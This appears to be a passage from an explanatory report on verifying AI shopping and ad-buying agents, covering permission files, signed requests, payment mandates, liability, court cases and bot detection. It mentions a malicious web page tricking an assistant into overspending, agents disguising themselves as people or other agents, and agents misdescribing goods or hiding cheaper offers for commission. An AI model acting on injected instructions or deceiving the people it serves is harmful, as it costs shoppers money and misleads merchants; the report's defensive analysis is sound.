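Publishers also have less reason to post the new file than they had to post ads.txt, which Google's filter pushed them to adopt. Sulvo says a missing adagents.json file has no effect on Google's auctions or the other auctions publishers use today. A publisher that doesn't expect orders from AI agents loses nothing by waiting.

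A buyer could save time by consulting AdCP's central registry instead of reading each publisher's file. But according to AdCP's developer documentation, only some of the registry's records come from adagents.json, while others carry labels such as "community" or "discovered". A buyer that wants the publisher's own permission would have to check each record's label.

### Why publishers want more detail, and why it goes stale

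In March 2026, PPC Land reported O'Kelley's argument for richer files. His main example is a streaming television broadcaster that might sell its best video directly, sell its banners through an exchange, and let a partner sell some programmes only in the countries and months for which the partner holds rights. Another company might manage a strip of recommended links at the bottom of the same page as the banners. In ads.txt, the exchange, the partner and the links company could all appear as RESELLER lines that look alike.

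A buyer that wants to deal with fewer resellers can't tell from those lines which ones to drop. It may drop a reseller that offers good video and keep one that sells links. With adagents.json, it could see what each agent sells before deciding.

Neal Richter, who co-wrote ads.cert and now works at Amazon, replied that the designers of ads.txt had considered such questions, and he offered to discuss how to fix or replace ads.txt. O'Kelley agreed that the designers had kept the format simple on purpose. That simplicity probably helped ads.txt spread, since a publisher could write the file by hand in an afternoon.

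O'Kelley also raised the main objection to his own proposal, that a transparency standard can add vague labels faster than it adds clarity. The many errors in ads.txt files support this objection, even though each line contains only three or four facts. An adagents.json entry can hold twice as many, including some that expire.

Publishers are much more likely to notice mistakes that block valid sales than mistakes that allow unauthorized ones. Suppose the magazine extends the reseller's contract to December but forgets to change the date in the file. Buyers that check dates will reject valid offers, the reseller will complain, and the magazine will correct the file. If the magazine instead ends the contract early and forgets to remove the entry, the reseller can keep selling and has no reason to mention it. As files go out of date, they are therefore likely to become too permissive. A publisher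 tired of complaints might also leave out the dates altogether, which would make adagents.json little more precise than ads.txt.

Software can prevent some of these errors. AdCP has an official tool for building and checking files, and a publisher with many websites can keep one file and point its other sites to it. Sulvo generates the file for its customers and automatically authorises its own selling route. This avoids typing errors, but a publisher should still read what its vendor has written, since resellers probably supplied many of the false DIRECT lines in ads.txt.

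Even a correct file can be hard to reach. Sulvo says this can happen when a website redirects visitors to an address where the file is missing, or when security settings block the folder it belongs in. It also tells publishers not to block unfamiliar software from reading the file. A publisher that blocks bots to protect its advertisers will have to make an exception for the file.

### What the Agent Registry checks

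IAB Tech Lab planned the Agent Registry as the "trust layer" for trading by agents, according to MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab's Katsur 'Clears The Air' On Agentic Mission*. Registration is free. A company has to supply the agent's name, a domain and the address where other software can reach the agent. PPC Land (2026) describes three checks:

- The company adds a code to its domain's public records, which proves that it controls the domain.
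- The registry tests whether the agent's address is working.
- The registry matches the company to its ID in the advertising industry's systems for recording privacy choices.

The privacy ID should be the most useful of these, because it ties the agent to a company that IAB Tech Lab already knows. IAB Tech Lab's documentation describes the ID as a check on every company, but the ID and the company's legal name were both optional in the application. Only one of the first ten entries, PubMatic's, showed an ID. IAB Tech Lab may have verified the others in some way that the entries don't show. If it didn't, a buyer could be sure of little except that the applicant controlled a domain and had a working agent.

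A listing also doesn't establish that the agent is authorized to sell a particular publisher's space. The buyer has to look in the publisher's own file for that. None of the three checks covers the agent's conduct, such as whether it describes its space accurately or delivers what it sold. Methbot's front company could probably have registered an agent without lying about its identity.

The registry had ten entries on 11 March 2026. Two belonged to the analytics company Burt Intelligence and one was the registry's own server, so only eight outside companies had registered. They included Amazon, and also PubMatic and Optable, which had both helped to launch AdCP. All ten entries used MCP, and none used A2A, the protocol designed for agents to talk to one another. Rijo's guide still listed ten entries at the end of August, but that number may have been out of date, so the registry's present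 size is unclear.

Another part of AAMP does restrict what some software can do. *Explaining ARTF* (Rijo, 2026) describes a framework for running one company's code inside another company's auction. For instance, a fraud-detection company can give its program to an exchange, which runs it in a sealed container in the exchange's data centre. The program can communicate only with the exchange's system. It must declare any proposed change to the auction, and the exchange can reject the change.

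This protects the exchange even if the fraud-detection company is dishonest, because a program without an outside connection can't send data about readers to anyone else. But the method only works for code that the exchange hosts. The reseller's agent runs on the reseller's computers, and the hotel chain sees only its messages. IAB Tech Lab has also planned "guardrails" that would include cryptographic checks and clear statements of an agent's intended actions. They were still in development in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

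### Finished standards and few live sales

By autumn 2026 both groups had published standards that companies could use, and both were still adding to them.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| AdCP 3.1, including adagents.json | Released for general use |
| Compulsory signing of AdCP requests | Planned for version 4.0 |
| IAB Tech Lab's framework for code inside auctions | Version 1.0 final in August 2026 |
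| AAMP 2.3 | Released on 30 July 2026 |
| AAMP 3.0, with a common format for proposals | Open for comment until 22 October 2026 |
| IAB Tech Lab's Agent Registry | Running since March 2026 |

MediaPost's *Tech Lab Updates Agentic Protocols, Releases AAMP 2.3* (2026) reported that the July release of AAMP 2.3 was meant to help companies move from trials into production. The draft of version 3.0 came less than two months later and covers the steps from an advertiser's request for proposals to the purchase, according to MediaPost's *Tech Lab Proposes RFP-To-Buy Process For Agentic Ads, Seeks Comment* (2026).

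A standard can be released for general use once its text is stable, even if few companies trade with it. Schlosser said in September 2026 that very little money passed through either AdCP or AAMP. He gave no figure, but he is well placed to know because Adform sells software to both buyers and sellers. MediaPost's July column *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026) found some adoption and said the dispute over standards had slowed it.

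PPC Land cites research from January 2026 in which two-thirds of advertisers said they were focusing on AI agents for buying ads and running campaigns. This is still consistent with Schlosser's account, because advertisers can focus on agents without letting them spend money. He thinks that buyers "don't crave for autonomy they crave for assistance", for example in finding television ad space that never reaches the open market.

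According to Rijo's guide, Adform has published 29 functions that outside agents can use on its buying platform, all of which only read data. The social network X offers 23, ten of which can change a live account. A PubMatic executive told AdExchanger that companies were testing agents on separate parts of a campaign, and that PubMatic had concentrated on troubleshooting.

None of this coverage documents a case in which an advertising agent impersonated a seller or cheated a buyer, though some cases may have gone unnoticed or unreported. Fraudsters also have little to gain from a market with so few sales, most of which a person approves, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the permission files and the registry work. A buyer could test them better by sending itself offers from unlisted agents, and from listed agents that exceed their permissions, then counting how many its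 software accepts.

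## Proving the identity and authority of AI shopping agents

When an AI agent places an order, the shop needs to know who runs the agent and what the shopper allowed it to buy. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets an agent sign its requests so that a shop can recognise the operator. Google's payment protocol records the shopper's limits, such as a maximum price, and Visa keeps a list of agents it has approved. These schemes work best when the shopper's agent deals directly with the shop. Neither Web Bot Auth nor Google's protocol yet covers an agent that hands the job to another agent.

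### How an agent signs a web request

A shop can't reliably recognise a bot by its user agent or IP address, because anyone can copy a user agent, and operators often rent their addresses from cloud companies that have many other customers. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose using a signature instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

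Suppose a company called Basketly runs a shopping assistant, which wants to open a page on a kettle shop's website.

1. Basketly creates a private key and posts the matching public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The assistant's software writes down a few facts about the request, including the shop's domain, the address of Basketly's directory, an ID for the key, and the times when the signature starts and expires. It should also add a random number that it won't reuse before the signature expires.
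3. The software signs these facts with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
4. The shop gets the public key from Basketly's directory, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time. It may also check whether it has seen the random number before.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key listed in Basketly's directory. According to Meunier and Major, it does not establish "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". Basketly could also abandon its address and start again under another. The shop can therefore recognise an operator it has dealt with before, but has no reason to trust a new one.

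The signature may cover as little as the shop's domain, in which case it works for any page or action on the shop's site until it expires. Someone who copied it from a request to view a kettle could attach it to an order. Operators can prevent this by also signing the page address and the type of request, and by keeping expiry times short. The contents of an order stay unprotected unless the agent signs a code calculated from them.

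A stolen key is hard to cancel. Basketly can delete it from the directory, but shops will accept it until they refresh their stored copies, which could take a day. A fraudster can also sign with his own key and pass as Basketly if a shop looks up keys by ID without checking whose directory they came from.

An outside investigator can use these signatures as evidence, unlike the shared codes in the second version of ads.cert, because only Basketly has its private key.

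### How Google's protocol records the shopper's limits

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to record what a shopper approved, which a signed web request alone doesn't show. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

The record consists of signed files called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. If the shopper is present, she approves the exact order. Otherwise she approves "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase.

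Suppose the woman in Leeds wants one new kettle, for at most £60, delivered by Friday. She gives the job to Basketly's assistant and goes to work. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would handle the purchase like this:

1. The assistant drafts the open mandates. A "trusted surface", which is ordinary software without a language model, shows them to her, and she approves them. They name the assistant's public key, so an agent without the matching private key can't use them.
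2. The assistant chooses a £55 kettle, and the merchant sends it a signed description of the order.
3. The assistant signs the closed mandates. They include a hash of the merchant's description, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order.
4. The company that holds her card details checks the Payment Mandate against her limits. It then releases a payment credential for this order.
5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against her limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order.

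AP2 treats the assistant as a possible attacker, so ordinary code has to make every check. If a malicious web page tricked the assistant into ordering a £400 coffee machine, the payment should fail at step 4.

The limits are easier to get wrong. The assistant drafts them, so it could leave out "new", and the shopper might approve the mandate without noticing. Her approval would then be good evidence that she authorized something she didn't want. A program must also be able to check each limit, which is easy for "at most £60" but hard for "quiet".

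To protect the shopper's privacy, the assistant shows each company only the limits that matter for its check. The current version of AP2 leaves the assistant to determine which limits matter, so a faulty assistant could withhold an important one. AP2 also lets one company fill several or all of the roles. If Basketly supplied the assistant, the trusted surface and the store of card details, the merchant would depend mostly on Basketly's word that a shopper had approved anything.

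### Visa keeps its own list of approved agents

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, but the merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

Cloudflare can run the check for a merchant. It confirms the signature, the time and the random number, then reads a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*. A merchant could let any approved agent browse but apply stricter checks to one that tries to pay.

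The agent can also identify the shopper. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for developers, describes an identity token, issued by Visa, that the agent can send along with details such as a loyalty number. The agent sends the token with the same random number as the request's signature, which ties the shopper's identity to that request. Visa says in its *Trusted Agent Protocol* that a merchant can verify that the agent has the user's permission to act. The checks that PPC Land lists show only that an approved agent signed the request, not that the shopper wanted the item.

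| | Web Bot Auth | AP2 | Visa's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a valid check proves | Someone with the operator's key sent the request | The order fits the approved limits | An agent approved by Visa sent the request |
| Who vouches for it | Whoever controls the operator's web address | The shopper, or a trusted company that provides her agent | Visa |
| Status in late 2026 | Draft that expires in February 2027 unless someone updates it | Version 0.2, released in April 2026 | Available to merchants |

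### Few purchases use agents so far

In October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected to double that number within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected purchases by agents to remain "very small" relative to Visa's business through the next four quarters. It also reports an estimate, cited by Mastercard, that agents are involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. The sample programs in AP2's documentation demonstrate the protocol but don't show how many real shops use it.

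Merchants are still preparing for AI shopping agents. In November, Visa began a programme with more than 50 companies in Asia and the Pacific to test, among other things, how to recognise a trusted agent (FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026)).

An approved agent may also be bad at shopping. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who hadn't stated all her needs. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst passed 28.9%. To pass, a model had to ask enough questions to justify its choice, so some failed runs may have ended in a good purchase. Customers could not have predicted the other failures from an agent's signature.

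### Research on passing authority to agents

Two research proposals from 2025 take a broader view of what agents need to prove. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token signed by the user states what the agent may do and for how long. A shop could then check the agent's permission separately from its identity. The paper also proposes translating instructions in ordinary language into precise permissions that a person can review. Basketly's assistant might lose the word "new" in that translation.

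In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that agents need shared systems around them, much as online shopping needed secure connections. Their proposals include tying an agent to a legally responsible person, certifying claims about how it behaves, and giving it an ID that others can use to report incidents. They also propose "rollbacks", which would undo an agent's actions. Card refunds already do something similar for purchases, even those that passed every earlier check.

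Both papers propose designs without testing them in working markets. The delegation token is more immediately useful to shops, but a long chain of agents needs something more, and *AIP*'s chained token is one candidate. In this kind of design, each agent passes on the original limits and can add stricter ones, but can't remove any.

### One kettle bought through two middlemen

Suppose Basketly's assistant asks a comparison agent for kettles. The comparison agent asks a reseller's agent, which offers a new kettle for £55 with delivery by Friday. The reseller has no stock. After the assistant pays, the reseller's agent orders a refurbished kettle from a merchant for £30 and has it sent to Leeds.

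| Link | Signature available | What it covers | Where her limits could get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper to assistant | Hers, on the open mandates | Her limits and the assistant's key | The assistant leaves one out of the draft |
| Assistant to comparison agent | The assistant's, under Web Bot Auth | The site it contacted, and perhaps the page and message | The assistant's message omits a limit |
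| Comparison agent to reseller's agent | The comparison agent's, under Web Bot Auth | Its own request | It rewrites the job as "cheap kettle" |
| Reseller's agent to merchant | The reseller's, on its own order | The reseller's limits | The merchant never sees that she wanted a new kettle |
| Merchant to payment company | The reseller's Payment Mandate | The £30 payment | The payment company checks only the reseller's limits |

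AP2's main check, made when the assistant pays the reseller, passes because the reseller has described the kettle as new. The reseller's purchase from the merchant also passes because the reseller did order a refurbished kettle. Every signature is valid, but the two sales are separate, and nothing connects the shopper's limits to the reseller's purchase. She does have the reseller's signed false description, which is better evidence than the buyer of a spoofed advertisement usually has.

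Extra signatures would not necessarily prove an agent's authority. Web Bot Auth lets an agent that forwards another agent's request sign over the first agent's signature. Meunier and Major explain that this proves the second agent forwarded a signed request, but not that the first agent authorised it to act. AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents to future work.

A chained token could carry the word "new" to the merchant, which could then refuse to send a refurbished kettle. But the reseller could avoid this by placing an ordinary order without the token. To prevent that, the assistant would have to refuse to pay until the merchant confirmed the same limits to it.

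Using the middlemen only to find offers is safer. If the assistant gets the signed order directly from the merchant, nobody in between can change the item or price without causing a hash mismatch. But no signature covers the offers left out, so the comparison agent could still hide a £40 kettle if the seller of the £55 one pays it a commission.

### Why 90% at each link gives 59% for the chain

Suppose an investigator can check each of the five links for 90% of purchases, and a gap at one link makes a gap at another neither more nor less likely. The share of purchases that the investigator can check from end to end is then

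0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%.

Out of 1,000 purchases, about 590 have a complete record and the rest have at least one gap. If the rate per link fell to 65%, 12% of purchases would have a complete record. PwC matched the same share of impressions in its first British advertising audit, although those chains varied in length.

The 59% figure assumes that gaps at different links are independent. The investigator could check 90% of the chains if the same 100 purchases had gaps at every link, but only 50% if no purchase had more than one gap. Among honest companies, the true figure would probably be above 59%, because a company that keeps poor records for one partner is likely to keep poor records for others, so gaps would cluster in the same purchases.

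Dishonest companies are a bigger problem for the calculation because they can choose where the gaps in the records are. A reseller that sends out refurbished kettles as new will prefer comparison agents that keep no logs and merchants that don't ask about the final customer. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 purchases are fraudulent. If the frauds were spread at random, about 30 would be among the 590 purchases with complete records. If the fraudsters all chose routes with gaps, the investigator would find no fraud among those 590, while 12% of the other 410 would be fraudulent.

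The investigator could easily conclude that the market was honest. Refusing every purchase with a gap would stop all 50 frauds, but it would also block 360 honest purchases. It would be cheaper to investigate a sample of the purchases with gaps and then drop the companies that keep causing the gaps.

### An operator that lends its key

Suppose Basketly has a good reputation with shops and rents its signing service to 300 other developers. Their agents send requests through Basketly's servers, and Basketly signs every request with the same key. Most of the developers run legitimate shopping assistants, but one tests stolen card numbers by making small purchases.

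Every request passes the signature check because each one comes from a holder of Basketly's key. The shop sees 300 unrelated businesses as one operator. This recreates dark pooling, with a shared key in place of a shared seller ID. The shop can block Basketly and lose the honest customers, or accept it and let the card tester in.

Web Bot Auth forbids tying a key to an individual, so even an honest operator's key may represent thousands of shoppers, and a shop can't identify a key shared by unrelated agents just by how many people use it. Meunier and Major advise against sharing one key among unrelated agents and recommend separate keys and directories for agents that an operator wants to tell apart. If Basketly did this, a shop could block one developer without affecting the other 299. But the shop can't tell from the signature whether Basketly has done so.

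Visa's approval would not solve this by itself, because an agent that borrowed an approved agent's key would also appear approved. Visa could, however, threaten to remove Basketly from its registry, which would cut it off from many shops at once. Sharing keys also weakens AP2. If several agents share the key named in a shopper's mandate, any of them that obtained the mandate could try to spend under it.

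A credential also doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over an honest agent. Experian, the credit-checking company, sells a service that ties a verified shopper to her device and agent. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Experian added a partner that monitors the agent's behaviour during each visit.

### Who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong

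Card payments give shoppers a protection that advertisers rarely have. If the kettle never arrives, the woman in Leeds can complain to the bank that issued her card. Under the card network's rules, her bank can take the money back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. The seller can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery record. If the seller has gone out of business, its bank normally bears the loss.

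The seller's bank therefore has a good reason to check whom it signs up. Ad exchanges have a weaker incentive, especially where "sequential liability" clauses shift losses to publishers.

These rules assume that a person made or approved the payment, and agents complicate some cases more than others.

| What went wrong | Who usually bears the loss now | What is unsettled for agents |
|---|---|---|
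| The kettle never arrives | The seller, or its bank | Little, if the shopper can tell who the seller was |
| A thief uses her card through an agent | The seller, or her bank if the bank had confirmed the payer's identity | Whether an agent's signature counts as confirmation |
| The assistant spends £90 despite a £60 limit | No clear rule | Whether she authorised the payment |
| The assistant buys a poor kettle within her limits | The shopper, unless she can return it | Whether the assistant's developer owes her anything |
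| The comparison agent hides a cheaper kettle | The shopper | How she would find out |

The £90 kettle is the hardest case. American law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a use counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A shopper who gives her assistant her card details may have given it apparent authority, whatever private limit she set. It is also unclear how a rule about "a person" applies to software.

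AP2's documentation raises the question of whether the user, the developer, the merchant or a payment company should be accountable for a wrong purchase. The protocol supplies evidence for deciding this but does not assign accountability, and its specification leaves the dispute procedure to others. If a purchase exceeded a mandate's £60 limit, the mandate would at least show that somebody failed to make a required check.

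Card networks already tend to move fraud losses from the merchant to the card issuer when the issuer has confirmed the shopper's identity. If they did the same for orders with a valid mandate, merchants would have a strong reason to check mandates, much as Google's filter gave publishers a reason to post ads.txt files. Issuers would probably resist until they trusted the companies that supply the agents.

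Refunds also have limits, even when the buyer notices the problem. Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first widely adopted uses of agents, and consumer protection rules often don't cover such payments. AP2's designers also plan to support instant bank transfers and digital currencies, which can be much harder to reverse than card payments.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

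A shopper may authorise an agent that the shop does not want. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon argued that this was unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won a court order barring the assistant from Amazon accounts.

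The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the shopper's computer and requests Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to click but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the shopper accesses Amazon.

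Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which Facebook blocked Power Ventures, a company that gathered users' social media accounts in one place. The same appeals court held in 2016 that Facebook could withdraw the company's access even though users had shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The judges did not think that case settled the question about Comet. An agent that logs in from its operator's own servers would be more like Power Ventures, so a court might well rule differently on it.

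The ruling concerned a temporary order and does not give agents a general right to shop anywhere. The case has returned to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. In September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision also doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken purchase. A bank might argue that if the agent is only a tool, the shopper made the £90 payment herself. But the judges were interpreting the word "access" in hacking laws, so their reasoning may carry little weight in a dispute about a card payment.

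The case shows why some operators may not want to identify their agents. An agent that signs its requests is easier to block, whereas a publisher that posted an ads.txt file protected its sales. Operators will have more reason to sign if shops reward them for it, for example by letting agents that sign their requests skip the tests meant to keep out bots.

### Proposals to make agents identify themselves

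Web Bot Auth is voluntary, and Meunier and Major say a shop can't infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature. Most people's browsers don't sign requests either. If the law required bots to be identified, a missing or false identity would matter more, at least once a website had shown that the visitor was a bot.

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI scraping bots to identify themselves and state their purpose. *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 300 publishing executives went to Washington in September to support it. New York lawmakers passed a narrower bill in June that covers AI crawlers on news sites. Both bills target software that collects content, so it is unclear whether they would cover a shopping agent that reads a product page to make a purchase.

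Such a law would mostly affect companies with a reputation and assets to protect. Card testers already break the law and would ignore this one, and a website would first have to detect their bots. The law would still help against respectable companies that disguise their bots because their competitors do.

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is considering what records agents should keep. Its call for evidence ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026 and made 30 requests on six themes, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). Among other things, the regulator asked how companies log an agent's identity alongside its actions in records that would reveal tampering. It also asked what developers should tell the companies that use their agents, so that each knows its responsibilities for personal data.

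The answers will inform guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, but they impose no duties yet. Better logs would help trace the refurbished kettle through the reseller to the merchant. But if every agent in the chain kept a full record, four companies might hold the shopper's address and shopping habits when only one or two needed them. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring each company to log the shopper's limits and the next agent's identity, but allowing only the company that delivers the kettle to keep her address.

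## Detecting AI agents that disguise themselves or deceive

An AI agent can pose as a person, pose as another agent, or identify itself correctly and then lie or cheat. Websites try to detect the first two by examining a visitor's browser, connection and behaviour. Tests in 2026 suggest that widely used tools miss many agents, although researchers with better data could tell agents from people almost perfectly. These detection methods don't show whether an agent keeps its promises, so a buyer has to check what it received, preferably before paying.

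### Each kind of deception needs different evidence

The table uses the invented companies from earlier examples, including Basketly, which runs a shopping assistant.

| Deception | Example | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent poses as a person | A bot opens the Leeds newspaper's pages so that the ads count as seen | Pointer movement, typing and scrolling; details of the browser and connection that don't fit together |
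| An agent poses as another agent | A program that tests stolen cards calls itself Basketly's assistant | Signed requests, the operator's known addresses, and whether the visitor behaves like the real assistant |
| A correctly identified agent lies or cheats | A reseller's agent sells a refurbished kettle as new | The kettle, the merchant's records, other buyers' complaints |

Even a perfect test of browsers would not catch the reseller's agent, because it told the truth about who it was.

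An AI agent can look like a person without anyone intending to deceive. Some assistants work inside the shopper's own browser, so a shop sees her computer and her home internet connection, and can't easily tell her clicks from the assistant's.

When an agent claims to be Basketly's assistant but doesn't sign its requests, a shop can compare its behaviour with that of the real assistant. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes how to identify the agent behind a visit by the timing of its traffic, the details of its connection and the way it uses the page. The method relies on differences between agents, which aren't always present. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria found in *FP-Agent* (2026) that three of the seven agents they tested could leave identical browser details when run on the same computer, though the agents could still be told apart by their typing and scrolling.

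### A bot may now be a customer

Shopping agents make it awkward to treat every bot visit as invalid traffic. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to find a kettle. The assistant opens a page of kettle reviews, where an ad for a kettle maker loads, and then orders a £55 kettle from a shop. The kettle maker paid to show its ad to a person and no person saw it, so it has a good case for a refund. But the shop made a sale, which it would have lost if it had used the advertiser's filter to turn away bots.

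Mark Zagorski of DoubleVerify argues in AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that the term "invalid traffic" no longer describes all non-human visits. He wants agents to identify themselves, independent companies to verify them, and the industry to count them under new or separate definitions. DoubleVerify would presumably sell some of that verification. His column also assumes that advertisers will want to reach agents. An advertiser could test that assumption by showing ads to a random half of visiting agents and comparing what the two halves buy.

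The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (July 2026) lists "human-involved" exposure to ads through AI agents as a grey area, and the Council still has to write rules for counting it. Another grey area is the harm to publishers whose sites attract uninvited AI crawlers, since a high rate of invalid traffic can make an honest site look fraudulent. The Council expects to finish its AI standards in phases by early 2027.

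IAB Tech Lab, one of the organisations that worked with the Council on the guidance, has a list of known bots that identifies software by name. But you can't tell from a name whether a shopper sent the agent, and an assistant in the shopper's own browser may not give a name.

A separate category for shopping agents would also give fraudsters a new label for their bots. If advertisers paid even a tenth of the normal price to reach agents, the owner of a fake recipe site could declare his bots to be shopping agents and charge for them. Advertisers could protect themselves by paying only when an agent buys something, but they would then have to guard against the click flooding that Uber complained of.

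### Two companies tested the competition

Resemble AI released a detector called RAD-S1 on 29 October 2026. It uses a visitor's pointer movements, typing rhythm and actions to classify the visitor as a person or an agent. The company says that RAD-S1 recognised at least 98.8% of the disguised agents in a test, and that six popular rival products recognised between 3.1% and 14.8%.

Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, points out that Resemble AI named the six tools but did not publish the number of visits, the list of agents or the rate at which RAD-S1 mistakes people for agents. Resemble AI ran the test itself, and without the list, readers cannot check whether it chose agents that RAD-S1 had already learned to recognise. The published results, like the Adalytics study of web crawlers, include no data on human visitors.

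In June 2026, DataDome, which sells protection against bots, sent ten test bots to the home pages of 21,491 heavily visited websites. It found that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through without a block or a challenge, and only 2.4% stopped all ten, according to Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*.

The sample is large, but a home page is a poor place to judge a site's defences. A shop has little reason to stop a bot from looking at its front page, and it may save its checks for logins and payments. A publisher may also let a bot in and later exclude the visit from its advertising count. In DataDome's own customer data, AI tools sent more than eight times as many requests to login pages in June 2026 as in January, which suggests that those pages deserve more attention. Testing login and payment pages would be much more informative about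 fraud, though DataDome would need the sites' permission to do it properly.

### Independent tests were better for detectors

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests of website defences against AI agents by researchers with no product to sell. The team, mostly from the French research institute Inria, set up nine websites with different defences, including puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, and sent six AI agents to them. Two agents, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, got past every defence in at least one configuration.

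The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 1,370 visits by agents, older automation software and people. It identified the source of a visit correctly 60% of the time from the visitor's internet address and network alone, and 99.3% of the time when it also had details of the connection and the browser. It could therefore recognise every agent, including the two that no defence had stopped. The "stealth" modes meant to hide some agents often made them easier to spot.

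The classifier would probably score below 99.3% on an ordinary website. All the human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers, so it had to recognise only a tiny sample of the machines that people use. It was also tested on the same agents it was trained on.

Wang and colleagues used a more varied group of people. They asked 56 students, using their own computers, to book a flight, shop and post on a forum, all on a test website. Seven AI agents did the same tasks 1,000 times each. The students moved the pointer continuously between clicks and typed with an uneven rhythm, while the agents did neither. A classifier that used both behaviour and browser details correctly classified every visit held back for testing.

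The classifier did worse on a task it had not seen in training. Its F1 score, which combines how many visits of each kind it found with how many of its labels were right, has a maximum of 1. When the classifier used behaviour alone, the score fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser details added, it stayed above 0.93. The classifier could also choose only among the seven agents and a person, so it would have mislabelled any new agent. As far as the researchers could tell, the agents weren't trying to hide, though a fraudster's agent might be.

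Wang and colleagues then enabled Cloudflare's free bot controls, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. They did not test Cloudflare's paid service. Their result makes it more believable that common tools miss most agents, but it doesn't support a figure as exact as 3.1%.

Another limit is that the classifier needed about a minute of behaviour to reach its best accuracy. A shop can wait that long and ask for more proof at the checkout, but an ad auction ends much sooner, so a buying platform would have to bid first and deduct bot traffic afterwards.

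### Why a good detector can be wrong a third of the time

The table compares two tools at a hypothetical shop that receives 100,000 visits, of which 2,000 (2%) are malicious. Each tool wrongly flags 1% of the 98,000 harmless visits.

| | Catches 90% of malicious visits | Catches 10% of malicious visits |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious visits flagged | 1,800 | 200 |
| Harmless visits flagged | 980 | 980 |
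| Share of alarms that are right | 65% | 17% |
| Malicious visits missed | 200 | 1,800 |

The better tool is wrong in about one alarm out of three, even though it makes a mistake on only 1% of harmless visitors. There are 49 harmless visits for each malicious one, so a small error rate produces many false alarms. If *m* is the share of visits that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the tool catches, and *f* the share of harmless visits that it flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

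*mc* / (*mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

This is why Resemble AI's missing error rate matters. Suppose RAD-S1 caught 98.8% of the malicious visits in this example. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless visitors, 95% of its alarms would be correct, but if it wrongly flagged one in twenty, only 29% would be.

The share of a tool's alarms that are right also depends on how much of a site's traffic is malicious. DataDome classed 15.4% of the requests to its customers' sites as bad bots. If the same share of the shop's visits were malicious, 94% of the better tool's alarms would be right. But DataDome's customers may pay for protection because they attract more attacks than most sites, so the tool's alarms would probably be right less often at a small shop.

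An agent detector also does not distinguish malicious agents from harmless ones. Suppose all 2,000 malicious visits come from agents, and another 3,000 harmless visits come from shoppers' assistants. A perfect agent detector would flag all 5,000 visits and no human ones, but only 40% of the flagged visits would be malicious. The shop would need other evidence, such as a signature or a payment record, to separate the two.

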